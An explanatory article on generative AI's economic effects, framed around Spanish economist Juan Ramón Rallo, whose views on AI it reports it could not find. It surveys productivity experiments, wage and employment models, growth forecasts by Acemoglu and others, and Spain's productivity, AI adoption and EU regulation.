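# Juan Ramón Rallo on generative AI, ChatGPT and productivity growth

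## Who Rallo is and what he has said about generative AI

Juan Ramón Rallo Julián is a Spanish economist and university professor who defends economic liberalism, in the European sense of free markets and limited government. Many Spaniards know him as a commentator. He writes columns for the newspaper La Razón and a blog called "Laissez faire" at the online newspaper El Confidencial, has a YouTube channel, and takes part in television debates. In May 2021, for instance, he appeared twice on the talk show laSexta noche, both times with the economist Gonzalo Bernardos among the other guests.

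Rallo belongs to the Austrian school, a tradition that began in Vienna in 1871 with Carl Menger and continued through Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Its members explain economic events by the choices of individuals and emphasize capital and market prices. Many of them, following Mises, hold that economists should deduce theory from basic axioms about human action and give statistics a secondary role. Most other economists reject that method. The school's principles do not settle what its members should think about a particular technology, so Austrian economists can disagree about, for example, how many hours a chatbot saves an accountant.

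Generative AI produces text, code, images or sound on request. It became a subject for newspaper columnists after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Economists have argued since then about how much such systems will raise workers' output and who will gain.

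### Rallo's record on AI

A search found no column, talk or interview by Rallo on AI or automation, from before or after ChatGPT's release. However, queries aimed at El Confidencial failed, and none targeted YouTube, the online newspaper Libertad Digital or the Instituto Juan de Mariana, a free-market think tank in Madrid. These are among the most likely places for him to have discussed the subject, so the result is only weak evidence that he hasn't. He comments on the economy often and may well have written about ChatGPT.

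Without dated statements from Rallo, there is no basis for saying whether he is optimistic about generative AI, whether he changed his mind between 2023 and 2026, or whether an earlier view about robots and jobs shaped his thinking. He may not hold the views that might be expected of a liberal economist, such as welcoming labour-saving technology and opposing its regulation. Economists can still examine, without knowing his views, whether generative AI makes workers more productive and, if so, what happens to their jobs and to the wider economy.

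### Labour productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Suppose a translation agency employs ten people for 40 hours a week each, and together they translate 200,000 words a week. Their productivity is 500 words an hour. The agency then starts using a language model for first drafts, and the same 200,000 words take 320 hours instead of 400. Productivity has risen 25%, to 625 words an hour.

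Output per hour and output per worker can diverge. If the agency keeps all ten translators but cuts their week to 32 hours, output per hour rises by 25% and output per worker doesn't change. Both rise by 25% if it keeps eight translators on full hours, or if it keeps all ten on full hours and sells 250,000 words. A productivity figure alone is therefore compatible with layoffs, a shorter week or a growing business.

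Which of these happens depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that labour is the agency's only cost, wages stay the same, and the agency passes the whole saving on to its customers. If the elasticity is one, customers buy more words but spend the same total amount, which pays for as many hours of translation as before the agency had the model. The agency needs more hours if the elasticity is higher and fewer if it is lower.

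### Total factor productivity

Workers also produce more per hour when they have more equipment. Economists try to separate that effect from everything else by calculating total factor productivity, or TFP: the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The usual starting point is a simple production function,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours worked and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is, under competitive conditions, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. For small changes the formula gives a convenient piece of accounting:

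growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1−α) × growth of L

If an economy's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital by 4% and its hours worked by 1%, and α is one third, then capital accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining percentage point is TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by about 2%, half of it from TFP and half from more capital per hour worked.

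This matters for AI because data centres and chips are capital. A country can raise its labour productivity by investing heavily in them, even if TFP barely moves. TFP growth is closer to getting more from the same resources, but it is measured as a residual, so it also reflects measurement errors and swings in demand as well as technical progress.

Some Austrian economists have a more basic objection to this kind of calculation. They see capital as a structure of very different goods, each useful at a particular stage of production and often useless elsewhere, so they doubt that one number, K, can represent it all. A warehouse full of AI chips and a fishing boat may have the same market value today but little else in common. The objection has some force, but most economists accept the simplification because without a total for capital they could not separate the contribution of investment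 from that of better technology.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Early forecasts of automation often assessed whole occupations. In the most famous, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2017 that 47% of US jobs faced a high risk of automation. Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the labor market in Spain*, describes that figure as now subject to methodological revision. Newer indices assess the separate tasks within a job. They show that exposure to generative AI is concentrated among educated, better-paid workers, while the older forecasts had pointed to routine manual jobs.

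Law is a good example of why it makes sense to count tasks. A solicitor drafts contracts, looks up precedents, advises clients and negotiates with the other side. A language model may draft a contract quickly but be of little use in the negotiation, so the question of whether AI can "do the job" has no good answer. A task is exposed if AI could perform it or speed it up substantially. That doesn't tell us whether any firm will use AI that way, or whether the worker will lose or gain.

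Counting tasks also shows why a large speedup on one task can produce a much smaller gain for the whole job. If the solicitor spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on drafting and AI halves that time, the week's work takes 35 hours, a productivity gain of about 14%. Even if drafting took no time, the gain would be only 33%, because the other 30 hours of work would remain. Larger gains require AI to help with more of the tasks, or the solicitor to reorganise the job around those that remain.

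### Substitutes and complements

AI substitutes for workers when it replaces their labour, and complements them when it makes their labour more valuable. This distinction appears in most of the economic debate about AI, including *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Mounk's interview with Garicano, a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics.

The same program can complement one worker while substituting for another. Automatic drafting complements a law firm partner, since it frees hours for clients who pay for the partner's judgement, but it may substitute for a trainee whose main work was drafting. The reverse may also happen, because in experiments, as Rodríguez Fernández notes, the productivity gains are largest for less experienced workers. That could make trainees worth hiring for work that once needed a senior colleague, so that the technology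 complements the trainee and substitutes for the senior colleague's experience.

In *Artificial intelligence and employment*, an article published by the Bank of Spain, Jimeno Serrano starts by noting that new technology, together with workers who adapted to it, has historically been a main source of productivity gains and higher living standards. Jimeno Serrano does not assume a good outcome this time, and argues that employment policy has to manage the change proactively. How useful the historical record is as a guide depends on whether AI leaves people enough tasks to adapt to.

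On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek considered the case where it does not. AI and robots are part of capital, so if they can substitute for more and more labour, which some leading AI companies say is their goal, capital's share of income will grow and labour's will shrink. The α in the production function above would then no longer be constant. The host compared this to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out, with capital as the ingredient that limits output once AI can do the labour. Korinek agreed with the comparison.

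Workers' total income can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, workers' income rises from 60 to 90. If output grows only 20%, to 120, the same fall in share reduces their income to 54.

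## What AI does to workers' output, wages and professions

Soon after ChatGPT's release, economists began to measure how much it adds to workers' output by giving it to some people and not to others. Three studies from 2023 shaped the early debate. Rallo is not known to have discussed them, but other economists have used similar results to draw conclusions about prices, wages and jobs.

### The first experiments

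Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks like those in their occupations, including delicate emails and cost-benefit analyses. A randomly chosen half had access to ChatGPT. Access cut the time taken by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%, Winn reported in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* (2023). Weaker writers gained more than strong ones. However, Winn notes that the tasks did not require precise factual accuracy or knowledge of a company's goals and customers, and much office work requires both.

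Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats. Because the company introduced it gradually, they could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. Among 5,179 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so its suggestions probably helped newcomers pick up some of their habits.

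The largest effect came from programming. Sida Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less time than the 161 minutes the others took. With so few programmers, the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be between 21% and 89%. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

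These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tools of 2023 suggested a sentence or a few lines of code, and a person decided what to do with each suggestion. Programmers in 2026 often hand an entire task to an AI agent and look at the result.

### Which workers gain most

If AI helps the weakest workers most, it should narrow differences in performance. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested whether that holds across a whole labour market. They gave a representative sample of working-age people in the UK tasks of varying complexity and ambiguity, and randomly encouraged some to use ChatGPT and discouraged others. ChatGPT improved performance and in most cases narrowed the gaps within occupational groups, but it did not narrow the gaps between occupations or levels of education.

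In a Spanish experiment, Roldán Monés (2024), the director of the research centre EsadeEcPol, randomly assigned help from ChatGPT to students preparing for one-on-one debates in a university competition. The help increased inequality in performance, contrary to most of the earlier literature.

The nature of the work may explain the difference. A customer with a billing problem usually needs an answer that experienced agents have already given many times, and a novice can copy it. A debater has to pick the best of many arguments and then defend it against a live opponent, and a strong debater is probably better at both. This explanation is a guess from a few studies, and students in a competition aren't employees. But it suggests economists should be careful about applying the customer support result to lawyers, managers or consultants, whose work is often more like a debate.

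### From experiments to ordinary workplaces

AI's effect on prices and wages depends on how much more of the final product workers turn out, since a firm can't sell a faster first draft. That increase depends on how much time AI saves across all their work, and a large study of ordinary workplaces found a much smaller saving than the experiments had.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. According to Fortune (2025), employees saved 3% of their time on average, and chatbots had a negligible effect on hours and pay. These early figures may be low because the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and workers have much better tools now. CaixaBank Research, the Spanish bank's economics department, adds that the final effect depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and whether they can reorganise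 their processes around it.

### From productivity to prices and jobs

The optimistic argument about jobs is that higher output per hour makes each unit cheaper to produce, and competition then forces firms to cut their prices. Customers buy more of the product or spend the money they save on something else, and somebody has to supply what they buy. Employment therefore holds up, and wages buy more. Economists often use this argument to explain why two centuries of machinery did not leave most people without work.

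The argument can be right for an economy and wrong for a particular profession. An illustration, which is not Rallo's, shows why. Take again a translation agency where labour is the only cost, wages are fixed and prices fall in line with costs. If AI multiplies output per hour by A, the price of a translated word falls to 1/A of what it was. With a price elasticity of demand of e, the same at every price, customers buy A^e times as many words. Each hour of work now yields A times as many words, so the hours the agency needs change by a factor of

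A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1)

If AI doubles output per hour (A = 2), the price halves, and the rest depends on how customers respond:

| Price elasticity (e) | Words sold | Spending on translation | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | +41% |

In the first row, the agency cuts 29% of its jobs, and its customers have 29% of their translation budget left over. If they spend it on restaurants or dentists, those businesses need more staff, so total employment need not fall. But a 50-year-old translator can't easily become a dentist, and the new jobs may be in another city or pay less.

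The example makes the outcome for workers look too good because it assumes that labour is the only cost. Suppose instead that wages are half of the agency's costs, and that the other half, such as rent and software, stays the same per word. Doubling output per hour then cuts the total cost and the price by only 25%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54% and employment falls by 23%. The result is the same if labour is the only cost but the agency faces so little competition that it keeps half of the saving.

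The elasticity would hardly matter with the time savings that the Danish workers reported. Saving 3% of working time gives an A of about 1.03, so the original formula implies that employment falls by 1.5% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 1.5% at an elasticity of 1.5, changes that few employers would notice. The elasticity becomes important if AI starts to double output across whole jobs.

### When wages can move

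Fixed wages are a fair assumption for one small agency, which has to pay roughly what its competitors pay, but not for a whole profession. If every agency needs fewer translators, some translators will accept lower rates to keep working, which will reduce prices further and restore some of the lost demand.

How the loss divides between pay and jobs depends on how easily people can leave. Let s be the percentage by which the hours people offer in a profession rise when its pay rises by one per cent. Pay then changes by a factor of A^((e−1)/(e+s)), and employment by that factor raised to the power s. With A = 2 and e = 0.5:

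- If nobody can leave the profession (s = 0), employment stays the same and pay falls by 50%.
- If s = 1, pay and employment both fall by 21%.
- If people move very easily (s is very large), pay barely changes and employment falls by 29%, as in the table.

At an elasticity of 1.5, with s = 1, pay and employment both rise by 15%. A legal translator with 20 years' experience is close to the first case, because few other jobs would reward that experience. Students can choose another degree. Pay in a declining profession is therefore likely to fall before the number of workers does.

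All of these are money wages. Translators also gain as consumers when prices fall, but few households spend much on translation. For real wages to rise broadly, AI would have to lower the prices of major household expenses such as housing, food and care, and language models do little to reduce rents.

AI can also change who is able to do a job. Cabrales (2026), in *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación*, argues that automation may raise or lower the experience a job requires, and that the resulting change in barriers to entry has counterintuitive effects on wages and employment. Satellite navigation, for example, made knowledge of a city's streets less valuable, so more people could drive a taxi, which tends to increase the number of drivers and reduce their pay. Software that does only the easy part of accounting has the opposite effect, because fewer people can handle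 the hard cases that remain, and those who can may earn more.

This casts doubt on a hopeful reading of the early experiments. If an AI assistant lets a novice perform almost as well as a veteran, the pay gap between them may narrow because the novice earns more or because the veteran earns less.

Garicano (2025) presents a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which the same technology helps workers at one stage and replaces them at another. While computing power is scarce relative to its uses, human time still limits production, and people work with AI on the tasks it does well. Once computing power is abundant, AI that can only advise gives everyone a partner and makes wages more equal, while AI that can act alone automates the work. If AI that acts alone is also better than nearly everyone, people contribute nothing to most tasks. The 2023 experiments tested AI that advises, so they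 are a weak guide to how agents will affect wages.

AI could also hurt workers outside the exposed professions. *La IA no viene a quitarte el trabajo* (2026), a column in El Español, predicts that AI will reduce the lowest wages instead of taking people's jobs. This seems to conflict with Rodríguez Fernández's survey of exposure indices, which suggests that educated, better-paid workers are more exposed. Both could be right if office workers who lose their jobs compete for lower-paid ones.

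### Junior staff and the professions

AI may affect young workers first. Cabrales expects it to favour seniority and make it harder for junior staff to get hired. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found early signs of this in American payroll records. In the first version of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Their method accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, but employers may have hired fewer young programmers for other reasons, such as having hired too many during the pandemic.

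Novices gain most from AI in experiments, while firms hire fewer of them. These findings are compatible because the experiments cover only novices who already have a job. An employer whose three trainees can each do more may decide that two are enough, or that a senior colleague with an AI agent needs no trainee. If many firms decide this, they will eventually run short of experienced staff, since today's seniors learned the work as trainees. Each firm has little reason to prevent this, because a trainee it pays to teach can leave for a competitor.

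Workers have usually adapted to new technology through education. Jimeno and Lamo (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y capital humano*, distinguish two kinds of past technical progress. One complemented people in occupations that need a high level of education or complex skills. The other automated routine tasks, typically manual ones, and freed workers for more productive activities. More schooling was sensible advice in either case. Jimeno and Lamo ask whether AI might endanger the link between technology and human capital. The exposure of well-paid graduates gives some reason to worry, because a law degree, for example, offers less protection if AI does the work that young lawyers used to do.

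Funcas' *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), a report from the research foundation of the Spanish savings banks, finds that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, and regards growing polarisation of wages and jobs as the main economic risk. According to El Español's *¿Por qué la IA no ha destruido aún miles de puestos* (2026), mass unemployment has not occurred because there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task. But an employer can cut a team from ten people to seven without automating any job completely, by automating some tasks and giving the rest to the seven who stay.

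Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel are more positive. In *Qué significa la IA para el crecimiento y el empleo*, they reject the view that AI will destroy jobs and argue that empirical studies suggest it can raise both employment and growth with the right policies. Their own research found that French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 later employed more people and sold more. This corresponds to the table's row for an elasticity above one, in which an adopter cuts its costs, wins customers and hires. But some of those customers probably came from competitors, which may have cut jobs, so the adopters' growth doesn't show whether employment rose across the industry. The French data also predate ChatGPT.

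Forecasts for Spain need similar care. Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España*, estimates effects on employment for 2025 to 2035, including gross displacement, which counts jobs lost to AI without subtracting the jobs that firms create elsewhere, so employment could rise even if the gross figure is large. In ”la Caixa” Foundation's *We don’t know whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates* (2026), Juan Gabriel Rodríguez, an economist at the Complutense University of Madrid who studies automation and wages, declined to predict AI's net effect on jobs, though he thinks the country must prepare. Declining to predict seems the most defensible position, given how little anyone knows about the elasticities.

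### Who receives the gains

Even if AI makes workers much more productive, the benefits may go to the owners of firms. The Danish study gives this objection some support. Fortune reported that workers received only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains as higher pay. For a time saving of 3%, that is a raise of about 0.1% to 0.2%, or roughly €30 to €60 a year on a salary of €30,000.

Some of the rest of the gain may have gone to customers through better service or lower prices, and workers may have taken some as longer breaks, so owners didn't necessarily keep all of it. Pay also adjusts slowly, and an employer who doesn't know that a chatbot is saving an employee an hour a week has no reason to raise that employee's pay.

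In Spain, Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University, has made the objection in a series of newspaper columns and has also written about employment. In *La aritmética del trabajo*, Dans (2023) reported a United Nations study according to which AI was unlikely to destroy the great majority of jobs but could automate a significant part of the tasks in them. In *Cuando el futuro del trabajo se repite*, Dans (2025) thought that AI would probably not eliminate work, though it might make it more fragmented and confusing. In *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, Dans (2026) emphasised that AI changes which tasks have value and how many people it takes to produce the same result, which he considers more disruptive than a single wave of layoffs. Producing only "the same result" implies that customers buy no more when prices fall, an elasticity of zero. Doubling productivity would then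 halve employment, but for most products the elasticity is higher.

His argument about distribution doesn't depend on that assumption. In *La IA no viene a liberarte*, Dans (2026) argues that AI will bring no revolution in welfare unless its gains are shared. In *Cae mal la inteligencia artificial*, Dans (2026) calls the dilemma political: AI could strengthen monopolies and leave millions of people out, or it could allow less compulsory work and a better material life for more people. He does not want to stop the technology, but asks how to redistribute what it produces.

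Economists who trust markets more usually answer that competition redistributes much of the gain. If AI halves a translation agency's costs and the agency keeps its old prices, a rival can undercut it, and the gain ends up with customers, most of whom are also workers. It is unknown whether Rallo would give this answer. The argument is good where new firms can enter easily, as in translation, but weaker where a few companies control something that everyone needs. If only two or three suppliers offer the best AI models, they can raise their fees until much of the saving goes to them, even if translation agencies compete fiercely.

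Distribution also determines whether people experience the same fall in working hours as a disaster or a benefit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports an American economist's remark that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Both cut a society's total working hours by 40%, but unemployment leaves four workers in ten without a wage, while a three-day week gives everyone two more days off. A shorter week maintains people's incomes only if hourly pay rises by two thirds, and employers will not offer that unless productivity has risen a great deal and workers can demand their share of the gains.

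Owners could also lose if wages fall too far. El Economista's *¿La IA puede destruir la economía de México y el mundo?* (2026) describes a model in which a race to replace workers with AI reduces consumption and the firms' own profits. This could happen, for example, among ten equal firms whose workers spend their wages evenly across all ten. A firm that cuts €100 of wages saves €100 but loses only €10 of sales, so every firm makes the cut. Each then loses €100 of sales. The result in the model depends on how quickly workers find new sources of income. It must also depend on what owners do with their extra profits in the meantime, since any euro they spend or invest also adds to some firm's sales.

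## From faster workers to economic growth in Spain and Europe

How much AI adds to a country's growth depends on how individual workers' time savings add up across the economy. Economists working from largely the same experiments have estimated the extra growth at anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point a year.

Rallo has no known forecast of his own, for Spain or anywhere else, but he does comment on subjects that bear on growth. In the first half of December 2025, his *Podcast de Juan Ramón Rallo* had episodes on the Spanish tax authority, the cost of public debt, the European Union's fine against X, and the poverty of young Spaniards, who he says are 75% poorer than 20 years ago. None of the 15 episodes from those two weeks has AI in its title, but they are a tiny sample of the 2,000 that the directory My Podcast Data counts. His interest in taxes and EU policy doesn't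 show that he blames either for how Europe uses AI.

### From one task to national output

Economists have a simple rule for converting savings on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy. It follows from a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

rise in TFP ≈ affected tasks' share of output × cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy produces €1,000 billion a year, and AI helps with tasks worth €50 billion, or 5% of the total. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14%, it frees labour and capital worth €7 billion. Using them elsewhere produces another €7 billion of goods and services, which raises output by 0.7%. The other €950 billion of work takes as much effort as before, so even a large saving on some tasks raises total output only slightly. This calculation also assumes that the freed workers find equally valuable work, so the gain is smaller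 if, for example, a translator loses her job and stays unemployed.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, applied the rule to the United States in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used estimates from earlier research that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which together make 4.6% of the economy. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average of 40% from the ChatGPT writing experiment and 14% from the customer support study. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% over a decade. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expected AI to help less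 with harder ones.

GDP should rise somewhat more than TFP, since better technology makes it worthwhile to invest. If capital grows at the same rate as output and hours worked stay the same, the growth formula for TFP becomes

growth of Y = growth of A ÷ (1−α)

With α at one third, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises output by about 1%. In Spain, where GDP is roughly €1.7 trillion, that would be a welcome but modest gain of €17 billion a year, or about €340 per resident.

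The result depends almost entirely on two numbers, both open to dispute. The following table shows how it changes with them. Only the first row uses Acemoglu's values.

| Share of the economy affected | Cost saving | Rise in TFP over ten years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1% |

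The first row is probably too low. The estimate that only 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom-built system. A subscription to a language model costs far less, so a firm can profit from using it for much smaller tasks. The estimate of cost savings is based on 2023 tools, and today's agents can save more time.

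Evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests smaller gains. The Danish workers saved only 3% of their time. If occupations with a quarter of a country's labour costs saved that much, and labour were 60% of all costs, the whole economy would save about 0.45% of its costs. This is even less than Acemoglu's estimate, although his is a forecast for a decade ahead.

### What the rule leaves out

Hulten's rule covers only the cost savings from using AI to do existing work, so it leaves out new products such as a new medicine. Acemoglu acknowledged that AI might lead to new products and scientific discoveries, but did not expect them to add much within ten years.

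Faster research could matter far more than cheaper office work, because it can raise the growth rate year after year. If AI helped scientists and engineers enough to raise annual TFP growth from 0.5% to 0.7%, the economy would be 2% more productive after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and about 6% more productive after 30. A one-off saving of 0.7% would still be 0.7% after 30 years. But new ideas have to pass through clinical trials, factories and building permits before they raise output, and AI speeds up some of those steps much less than others.

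The rule also assumes a fixed list of affected tasks, although AI keeps adding to it. On the other hand, it can overstate the gain when AI improves a great deal at a few tasks. As those tasks become cheaper, they make up a smaller share of total costs, so further improvements matter less. The remaining tasks limit the gain, as they do for the solicitor who drafts with AI. If tasks worth 20% of output became free, and the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, output could rise by only 25%.

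AI may also take time to raise productivity. *Los efectos macroeconómicos de la inteligencia artificial*, from the Spanish bank Santander, describes AI investment and adoption as accelerating, while the effect on productivity is less evident so far. The bank's researchers think AI may become a general-purpose technology, one that changes production in most industries, as electricity did. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings and workflows around the motors. Firms that reorganise around AI spend many hours on training and new procedures. Those hours count as a cost immediately but bring in revenue only later, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

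Some economists doubt that the rise will last. A commentary on Data Noticias describes AI as a very powerful technology but calls the hope of a sustained increase in measured productivity and GDP growth probably an illusion, citing earlier experience with computers. Computers did raise American productivity growth, but only temporarily. It rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, largely thanks to information technology, and then fell back to about half that rate.

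AI may also speed up work that only offsets other people's work. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to write twice as many pages, the lawyers become more productive by one measure, but their clients gain nothing.

High share prices are weak evidence for a boom. *IA, macroeconomía y mercados* (2026), an article in the Spanish journal Cuadernos de Información Económica, argues that AI can raise productivity but that investors have overvalued AI-linked assets, and it describes a growing gap between financial markets and the real economy. Even if investors are right about the profits of a few technology companies, those profits could come from market power rather than higher output elsewhere.

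### Newer estimates

Later research has mostly widened the range of forecasts. Aghion and colleagues reject the view that AI will have only moderate effects on productivity growth. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Aghion and Bunel put different published values into Acemoglu's formula and obtained between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's result. They therefore disagree with Acemoglu mostly about how many tasks firms will hand to AI and how much firms will save, and much less about economic theory.

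The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would make American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. Two months later the AI company Anthropic published a far larger estimate, that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. Its researchers had its model Claude estimate, from 100,000 conversations with Claude, how much time AI saves on each kind of task, but they did not count the time people spend checking the answers. When Anthropic allowed for tasks on which Claude fails, in January 2026, the figure fell to roughly one point, which is still more than ten times Acemoglu's.

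At Davos in January 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026) introduced a discussion of AI with forecasts, including a 15% increase in labour output across advanced economies. A forecast of this kind means little without a date, because a 15% increase is about 1.4% a year over ten years but less than 0.5% a year over thirty.

The most useful estimate for Europe comes from *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), in which the International Monetary Fund economists Misch, Park and colleagues adapted Acemoglu's method to 31 European countries. They estimated that AI would raise TFP by around 1% in total over five years. The gains were larger in richer countries, where high wages make saving labour more worthwhile and more people work in exposed occupations. An OECD study of the G7 countries from the same year found a similar pattern. It estimated that AI would add 0.4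 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors, and up to 50% less in some others. Spain, with its large tourism industry, is probably closer to the lower group.

Even a small productivity gain would help an ageing country. The consultancy Afi's *Impacto de las tecnologías GPT en la economía española* (2023) presents AI as an opportunity to maintain, or even improve, Spain's standard of living, measured by GDP per head. GDP per head is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per inhabitant. If retirements reduce hours per inhabitant by 0.5% a year, output per hour has to grow by about the same rate to keep GDP per head constant.

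### Why Spanish productivity was weak before AI

Spain's productivity problem is much older than ChatGPT. According to the BBVA Foundation and the Valencian research institute Ivie, Spanish total factor productivity (TFP) fell by about 7% between 2000 and 2022, while American TFP rose by more than 15%. Spain's GDP has grown quickly in recent years, by around 3% in both 2024 and 2025, but much of that growth came from more people working, many of them immigrants.

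One explanation is that labour and capital have stayed in less productive firms. Matilde Mas and Dirk Pilat write in El País (2024) that a country's productivity rises when its most productive firms, which are often those that use AI, gain market share and its least productive firms shrink or close. They add that this process has slowed in Spain over recent decades and that a high proportion of Spanish firms have low productivity.

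Shifting work to more productive firms can raise a country's average productivity even if no firm improves. Suppose one firm produces €60 an hour and another €30, and each accounts for half of all hours worked, so the average is €45. If a tenth of all hours moves from the second firm to the first, the average rises to €48, a gain of nearly 7%. That is ten times the effect Acemoglu expects from AI in a decade. If the more productive firms can't expand, AI may raise their productivity but do little for the country's.

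García-Santana, Moral-Benito and colleagues found strong support for this explanation in *Growing Like Spain* (2020). Spain's economy grew by 3.5% a year between 1995 and 2007 while its TFP fell by 0.7% a year, and they traced the fall mainly to resources being allocated less efficiently among firms in the same industry. Allocation worsened more in industries where success depends more on the government, for example through licences. An economist who favours free markets could fairly cite this as evidence against political interference in business. The finding has little to do with technology regulation, though, and cheap credit during the property boom also helped the wrong firms expand.

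Skills and research matter too. About a quarter of Spaniards aged 25 to 34 left education without completing upper secondary school, nearly twice the OECD average. Spain spends about 1.5% of GDP on research and development, compared with 2.2% in the EU and around 3.5% in the United States. A firm can subscribe to a language model in minutes, but it needs capable managers to reorganise work around it.

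### Adoption in Spain, the EU and the United States

In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Spain was close to the average, and Denmark had the highest rate, at 42%. The US Census Bureau found a rate of roughly 17% to 18% at the end of 2025, but its survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees and asks only about the previous two weeks, so the numbers don't show that European firms are ahead.

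Surveys of individuals suggest that Americans use AI more than Europeans do. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 37% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2025. Eurostat reported 15% for the EU that year, but that is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including pensioners and students. Among people with jobs, the European figure would be roughly a quarter. The gap is still substantial, but much smaller than the one between the published figures.

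Firm size probably explains part of Spain's position. Across the EU, 55% of large firms used AI in 2025, but only 17% of firms with 10 to 49 employees did, and more than nine in ten Spanish firms have fewer than 10 employees. Bad management may also keep firms from both growing and adopting new technology, and making those firms larger would not fix their management.

Mas and Pilat report that venture capital investment in Spanish AI companies rose from only $270 million in 2020 to more than $1.5 billion in 2023. Private AI investment in the United States was $67 billion in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Relative to GDP, that is about two and a half times Spain's figure, although the two measures are not identical.

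### Regulation, taxes and energy

The EU's AI Act is the most obvious target for critics of European policy. Garicano, a former member of the European Parliament, discussed what the programme calls Europe's AI regulation problem on a podcast by the research organisation Epoch AI, which describes him as deeply concerned about the EU's response to the technology. Suarez Puga (2026) explains in *¿Regular Para Innovar?* that the Act aims to harmonise the development and use of AI across the single market and to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. It bans a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring by governments, and sets demanding requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan, but it places hardly any new obligations on an accountant who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

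Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, because many of these costs are the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose that meeting the rules for a high-risk system costs €20,000, that an employee costs €40,000 a year and that AI saves 3% of everyone's time. A firm with 500 employees saves €600,000 a year and recovers the cost in less than two weeks. A firm with ten employees saves €12,000 a year and takes 20 months to recover it. But harmonisation helps small firms, since a small software company that wants to sell across Europe would otherwise have to learn up to 27 sets of national rules.

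The IMF economists estimated that Europe's productivity gain from AI would shrink by more than 30% if EU and national rules on AI safety, data privacy and professional qualifications halved AI's potential in the tasks and industries they affect. On a gain of 1%, that is a loss of about 0.3% of output after five years, which is large relative to the benefits of AI but small relative to the gap with the United States. The economists assumed the halving rather than observing it.

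In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi found that EU labour productivity had fallen from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80%. The EU's AI Act can explain little of that decline, because almost all of it came before the EU had any law on AI. The Act's obligations were scheduled to take effect in stages until mid-2027, according to the Spanish business school IESE (2024), and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

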